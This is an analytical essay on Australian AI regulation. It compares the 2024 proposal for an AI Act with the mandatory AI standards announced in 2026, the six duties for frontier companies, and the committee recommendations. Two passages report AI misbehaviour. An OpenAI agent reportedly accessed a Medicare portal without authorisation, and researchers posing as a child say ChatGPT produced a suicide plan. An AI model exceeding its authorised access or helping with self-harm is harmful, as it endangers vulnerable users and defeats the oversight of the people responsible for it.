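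The timing gives Husic's explanation some support. In January 2025, the month of Trump's inauguration, he said the guardrails were in their final stages. Riley, in *Husic’s AI regulatory plans upended by freewheeling Trump*, then reported that the government had paused them, and attributed the pause to an American administration heading in the opposite direction. Riley's report appeared more than a year before Husic said anything similar on *Four Corners*, so he didn't invent the explanation afterwards to embarrass his successor.

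But Husic was still the minister when Riley wrote. Fraser says the proposal "evaporated" when Ayres replaced Husic, which is too simple because the pause came earlier. Husic's "we" may be more accurate than he intended, because if the government backed down in early 2025, it did so while he was in charge of the policy, and he didn't say so publicly then.

Other explanations fit the same dates. An election was due by May 2025, and governments often put off contentious bills before one. In June 2025, Husic himself blamed "hard heads" in the Treasury. The Productivity Commission's advice in August gave ministers an economic reason to drop the guardrails, and some Labor colleagues opposed them anyway. Ministers would also have wanted to keep the data-centre investment that companies had announced, whoever was US president. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources said those plans could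 grow to more than $100 billion. The government's plan does mention an agreement with Washington to develop a "Technology Prosperity Deal" covering AI among other things. That gave the government a reason to avoid a quarrel with the United States, but it doesn't show that the government dropped the guardrails for that reason.

Husic had first-hand knowledge of the pause, but he had left the ministry well before the government announced its final decision in December. Ayres was there for that decision, but he has an obvious interest in denying that a foreign president influenced it. The evidence shows that American pressure existed and that the guardrails stalled at about the time it grew, but it can't show how much weight ministers gave that pressure or whether they would have passed an AI Act without it. The prime minister's later conduct doesn't settle the question either. AAP News' *'Wait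 and see': PM unfazed by Trump call to let AI rip* reported in September 2026 that Anthony Albanese would keep pressing countries to adopt AI guardrails despite Trump's opposition, but by then the policy had changed.

### Whether a 2026 Act would be out of date by 2027

Ayres also told *Four Corners* he was "yet to be persuaded" that an Act developed in 2026 would be adequate for 2027, "let alone 2030". Charlton had gone further the previous November, when he said that any rules made that day would "unquestionably be out of date in six months or twelve months' time", according to the transcript Ayres published.

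Ayres's objection can be checked against the guardrails, which were fourteen months old when Charlton spoke and nearly two years old when *Four Corners* went to air. AI had changed enormously in that time, yet duties such as testing a system before release and keeping records were as usable as they had been in 2024. The suggested computing threshold for general-purpose models had probably aged worst, because how much a model can do with a given amount of computation keeps changing. The objection is a good reason to keep a number like that out of a statute, but it is much less persuasive against the duties themselves.

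Parliament often deals with the problem by putting a duty in an Act and leaving the detail to regulations or codes, which are quicker to change. Under Australian workplace safety law, for example, employers must protect workers as far as is reasonably practicable, and regulations and codes explain what that involves for particular hazards. The Online Safety Act, one of the laws the plan relied on, leaves much of the detail to industry codes. The Australian Government had also committed itself to a "Digital Duty of Care", so ministers evidently thought that a law of this kind could last. The duty would require technology companies to make their products safer and have systems to prevent a range of online harms. The Attorney-General's Department later described it as putting the onus on AI companies to build in safety.

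*Four Corners* reported a case that shows how such a duty might apply to AI. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a child thinking about suicide. The group's chief executive said ChatGPT had written a full suicide plan within 65 minutes. OpenAI replied that it had safeguards and was strengthening them. An Act could require developers to test a chatbot for this kind of failure before release, and a regulator could update the required tests as models changed, without Parliament having to amend the Act.

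Several of Australia's neighbours have chosen something similar. *Australia's official plan for AI safety isn't much more than a single dot point*, a commentary from ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, noted that South Korea, Japan and Taiwan had passed AI laws. It said governments in the region were doing so mainly to give themselves powers to respond when necessary. It also noted that the European Union was struggling to put its own rules on high-risk AI into practice, which gives Ayres some support.

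An Act that left the definition of high-risk AI to regulations would at first have given businesses such as MYOB little of the certainty they wanted, and it would have given ministers and regulators wide discretion. But the plan left businesses just as uncertain, because the government reserved the right to intervene without saying when or how.

The main difficulty with Ayres's argument that laws go out of date is that existing laws do too. The government had cited Australia's "robust privacy protections" as a reason to rely on current law. Ed Santow of the Human Technology Institute, who led an inquiry into AI as human rights commissioner, told *Four Corners* that privacy law was "dangerously out of date" and that most of it predated the internet. He thought updating it was probably the biggest single step the government could take to protect people's personal information from misuse by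 AI. Piper Alderman's *Australia now has a National AI Plan* reported that the attorney-general had similarly called the legislation "not fit for the digital age", and reform was under way.

Santow's point doesn't prove that Australia needs an AI Act, because Parliament could modernise the Privacy Act without one. But it is hard to argue that a law written in 2026 will be out of date by 2027 and also that the Privacy Act, passed in 1988, is a sound foundation.

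Within weeks of the *Four Corners* interview, Albanese promised legislation after all. When asked what had changed, Ayres said in *Interview with Patricia Karvelas, ABC Afternoon Briefing* that the government had been "working through these issues" since his appointment.

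## The mandatory AI standards announced in 2026, compared with Husic's AI Act

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the new law in a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026. The government would write mandatory Australian Standards for AI, and he expected Parliament to legislate them early in 2027. An Office of AI, which opened in his department that day, would coordinate the work. Rintoul recalled in *Anthony Albanese’s artificial intelligence pivot to aggressive government regulation* that Albanese had previously rejected Husic's economy-wide Act. Albanese now declared an end to the government's case-by-case approach.

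The government's firmest commitments concerned large data centres. In Anthony Albanese's official statement, *AI in Australia's interests* (2026), it promised to legally require their operators to underwrite new power supply, pay their full share of grid connection costs, cut consumption when the grid needed it, and use water efficiently. These rules would give legal force to the expectations the government had published in March.

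Albanese said no company should train AI on Australian creative work without the artist's control, but the attorney-general was still working on how to pay artists. The government published its consumer safety priorities separately on 20 July, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) listed productivity, education and labour rights among the standards' other subjects. Inside Story described an Office that would also coordinate policy on defence and communications.

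The law would be much narrower than that, judging by Ayres's interview with Karvelas that afternoon. She asked whether Husic had been right about guardrails, since the government now seemed to be taking his approach. Ayres replied that Albanese had announced standards for large data centres, but did not say whether Husic had been right. He credited his predecessor with establishing the National AI Centre, which works on AI adoption, and presented the new law as the next stage of a "steady workmanlike process" that had begun in mid-2025. Industrial relations law would still cover AI in workplaces. By its own account, the government was not adopting Husic's guardrails in July.

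Aaron Violi, an opposition shadow minister, called this "a really confusing interview" and said that data centres and AI regulation were "two separate issues", as Greene, Richardson and Rintoul reported in *Anthony Albanese vows to protect Australian creatives from having work ripped off*. Violi had a point, since a data centre can run on solar power and recycled water and still host a hiring tool that rejects women. His leader, Angus Taylor, said the Office was just more bureaucracy and dismissed the speech as "motherhood statements", meaning platitudes. David Shoebridge of the Greens thought an office inside the prime minister's department was too weak, and called for an independent regulator with "real statutory powers".

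Albanese said he did not want to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk", because Australia might miss out on investment, according to de Silva, Shteyman and Ikonomou in *New rules for AI as critics lash 'energy vampires'*. But he also argued that clear standards would attract investors. Husic's department had made much the same case for the guardrails in 2024, and the Productivity Commission had disputed it. Anthropic, which had been lobbying for clarity on copyright in connection with a $21.6 billion investment, said it respected the process and took its responsibility to meet the government's terms seriously. This slightly supports Albanese's argument, though a company that was still negotiating was unlikely to say otherwise.

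### Husic's response in July

The "doomed to failure" quote in the SBS headline came from remarks Husic made on Sky News the day before the speech, and it was not about Albanese's plan. FBC News' *'Getting this right'* (2026), which carried a report from the news agency AAP, quotes him as saying that giving big technology companies social licence, or public acceptance of what they do, was a path "sadly doomed to failure". He said self-regulation had not worked in a couple of decades of trying, and no company would bring in guardrails while its competitors went without. This is an argument for mandatory rules, so it supports the announcement more than it undermines it. The government also talked about social licence, but Charlton said he wanted one that was "clear and enforceable".

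On the day of the speech, Husic told ABC Radio Sydney it was good to see the government finally acting on the risks of AI. He complained that Australia had delivered "a faster response to dangerous strawberries" than to high-risk AI, as The New Daily reported in *PM outlines standards for AI, data centres in major speech*. In 2018, the government of the day had cracked down after people hid needles in supermarket strawberries. Husic also repeated that AI posed risks in many areas and that a "Whac-A-Mole approach" was not good enough.

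Husic's strawberry comparison is fair as a complaint about speed, because his department had begun consulting on AI three years earlier. It is weaker as an argument for an AI Act. Tampering with food was already a crime in 2018, and Parliament could act within days partly because it only had to amend an existing law.

A day later, Husic called the announcement "the start of a shift" and said he expected more details in due course. He was pleased that the government had begun to deal with AI's risks in a "uniform, nationally consistent way", which is close to the "solid and uniform" law he had asked for in June 2025. But the uniform rules proposed at that point were mostly about electricity and water, and the government had barely begun to describe the law on AI risk that he was welcoming. He also spoke almost four months before the government proposed a safety regulator, so he was not endorsing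 one.

### The six duties for frontier AI companies

On 10 November, Albanese extended the standards to frontier AI companies, the developers of the most technologically advanced models. The extension followed an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access in June to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which the company did not disclose to the government until September. In *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, So (2026) listed six duties. A frontier AI company would have to:

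1. maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
2. identify and reduce major risks from its models;
3. notify the government of cybersecurity incidents;
4. allow independent assessment of its models;
5. publish and maintain a safety and security framework covering governance, risk management and transparency;
6. adapt as standards and rules change with the technology.

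A new AI safety regulator would enforce these duties. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it could impose "significant penalties" on companies that breached their safety and security obligations, refused independent checks or failed to notify the government rapidly. Reports of the announcement gave no penalty amounts.

The AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments. The fourth duty would give it access to models, which it had lacked, but it would still need to find, on its small budget, people who could test the most advanced ones. Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?"

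Criminal penalties are also possible. After the incident, government agencies conducted a rapid review, and the government accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One was to consider criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company could commit this offence if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. By accepting this recommendation, the government agreed only to consider the two measures.

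The sixth duty would require companies to adapt as the rules changed, which partly addresses Ayres's own objection that an AI Act would soon be out of date.

The duty to report incidents came after an incident had gone unreported, which looks a lot like the Whac-A-Mole regulation Husic had warned about. But his ten guardrails might have missed this incident too, because none of them required developers to report security incidents to the government. The tests his department proposed for general-purpose models might have helped if they had applied to overseas developers.

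### How the standards differ from the 2024 proposal

Husic's AI Act never became a bill, so the best guide to what it would have contained is his department's 2024 proposals paper, taken together with the paper's option of a single Act.

| | AI Act option in the 2024 paper | Australian Standards for AI, as of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, and developers of general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia, and large data centres |
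| Which uses | Any use that could seriously harm people, in any industry | No test based on use; the safety duties depend on who developed the model |
| Duties | Ten guardrails, from risk management and testing to notice and complaints | Six safety and security duties, plus energy and water rules for data centres and copyright protections |
| Who enforces | An independent AI regulator, either new or an existing body with wider powers | A new AI safety regulator, with the AI Safety Institute assessing models |
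| Penalties | Left to the consultation | "Significant", with criminal penalties under consideration |
| Legal status | A consultation proposal that never reached Parliament | Announced policy, with legislation due in early 2027 |

Husic's department sorted AI mainly by what people use it for, while Albanese's safety duties depend on who built the model. Albanese's approach addresses some of the objections raised by Husic's Labor colleagues. Ananda-Rajah feared for the local AI industry, and a law limited to frontier companies would probably not cover an Australian start-up's first model. The law's reach depends heavily on how the bill defines a frontier AI company, and a threshold based on training computation could quickly go out of date.

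The government also now proposes to regulate the foreign developers that other opponents of an Act had thought Australia could not regulate. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the duties would apply to all frontier AI companies "operating in Australia", which may not include a developer that only sells a chatbot from abroad.

OpenAI, at least, seems willing to comply. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that OpenAI would support mandatory incident reporting, and the company said in November that it would work with the government on the legislation. The government has more leverage over OpenAI than over most foreign developers because the company is involved in building a very large data centre outside Sydney, as The Straits Times noted in *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

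Four of the six duties, those on security, risk management, published accountability and model assessment, have rough counterparts among the guardrails. The new standards are stricter on assessment in one respect, because a frontier company would have to let someone else examine its model, whereas Husic's department would have let a developer assess its own system. But the guardrails required an assessment before release, and the announcement, as reported, did not settle whether a company could release its model before the assessors had finished. If it could, the duty would be weaker.

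The largest omissions are the guardrails that protect people affected by an AI system's decisions. The six duties do not include human oversight of individual decisions, telling people that AI is assessing them, or giving them a way to complain. They also have no equivalent of the guardrails on checking the quality of training data and sharing information with other companies in the supply chain.

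The government has moved some way towards Husic's position on enforcement. The new body would supervise a small number of developers and leave everyone else to existing regulators, so it doesn't quite contradict Charlton's case against a single AI regulator. But the Productivity Commission had wanted the government to treat a law like this, specific to AI and with its own regulator, as a last resort.

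### The hiring tool under the new standards

If Parliament passes the standards as announced, the software company that built the CV scanner would owe none of the six duties, because it is not a frontier AI company. The supermarket that uses the scanner to reject applicants would owe none either.

The answer changes little if the software company built its scanner on a frontier model. The developer of that model would have to identify and reduce major risks, but a test of whether a model can break into computer systems would not reveal that a CV scanner marks women down. The regulator might conceivably treat discrimination as a major risk, but it would still assess the underlying model, not the finished product, which the supermarket might have retrained on its own hiring records.

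The "failure to prevent" offence could in principle apply more widely, because the review described it as covering any company responsible for developing a model that engages in harmful conduct. But biased hiring is generally a civil matter in Australia, and the government may never create the offence.

That leaves only discrimination law and the new privacy disclosures to cover hiring tools, as under the National AI Plan, even though hiring was Husic's example of high-risk AI. Nobody would have to test a tool for bias before selling it, tell applicants directly that software had assessed them, or give them a new way to contest the result.

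### The unions' welcome and the parliamentary committee

Trade unions praised the November announcement but were still worried about AI at work. The union federation ACTU said in *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation* that it had wanted legislated protections and an empowered regulator since 2024, and that the Medicare incident showed AI companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves. It also wanted protection against "harmful deployment" by employers that use AI to cut jobs or intensify work. It cited the airline Qantas, which had announced that day that it would cut and outsource 850 jobs as it accelerated its use of AI. None of the six duties would apply to Qantas, because it uses AI but does not develop frontier models.

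Both houses of Parliament set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026 to examine AI policy, according to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). On 12 October, the committee sent Albanese early advice that went further than the government later did. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that the committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

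Jonno Duniam, a senator from the opposition Liberal Party, co-chaired the committee. Two years earlier, Coalition senators had dissented from the Senate committee's call for an AI Act. The two main parties seem to have found it easier to agree on binding checks for a few powerful developers than on duties for every business with a high-risk use of AI.

The committee released its final report by 24 November, ahead of its 30 November deadline. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* lists more than 40 recommendations, including a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI and a mechanism to pay copyright holders, with penalties for companies that don't comply. The committee's report also covered the proposed safety regulator. According to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*, the committee also wanted conditions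 on companies training advanced models in Australia and some computing capacity reserved for domestic use. Reserving capacity resembles the privileged access for Australian businesses that Husic proposed in February.

Neither article mentions an AI Act, though one was the Senate committee's first recommendation in 2024. Both articles are short, so the omission isn't conclusive, but Dynamic Business was writing for small businesses, and a proposal to regulate AI across the economy would have mattered more to them than most of what it reported.

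The two committees also differed on AI at work. The Senate committee had wanted AI that affects workers' rights classed as high-risk, which would have made it subject to binding duties. The 2026 committee heard that staff often feel management has imposed AI on them, and recommended that the government encourage employers to consult workers before introducing it. Consultation might help the supermarket's existing staff, but it would do little for job applicants.
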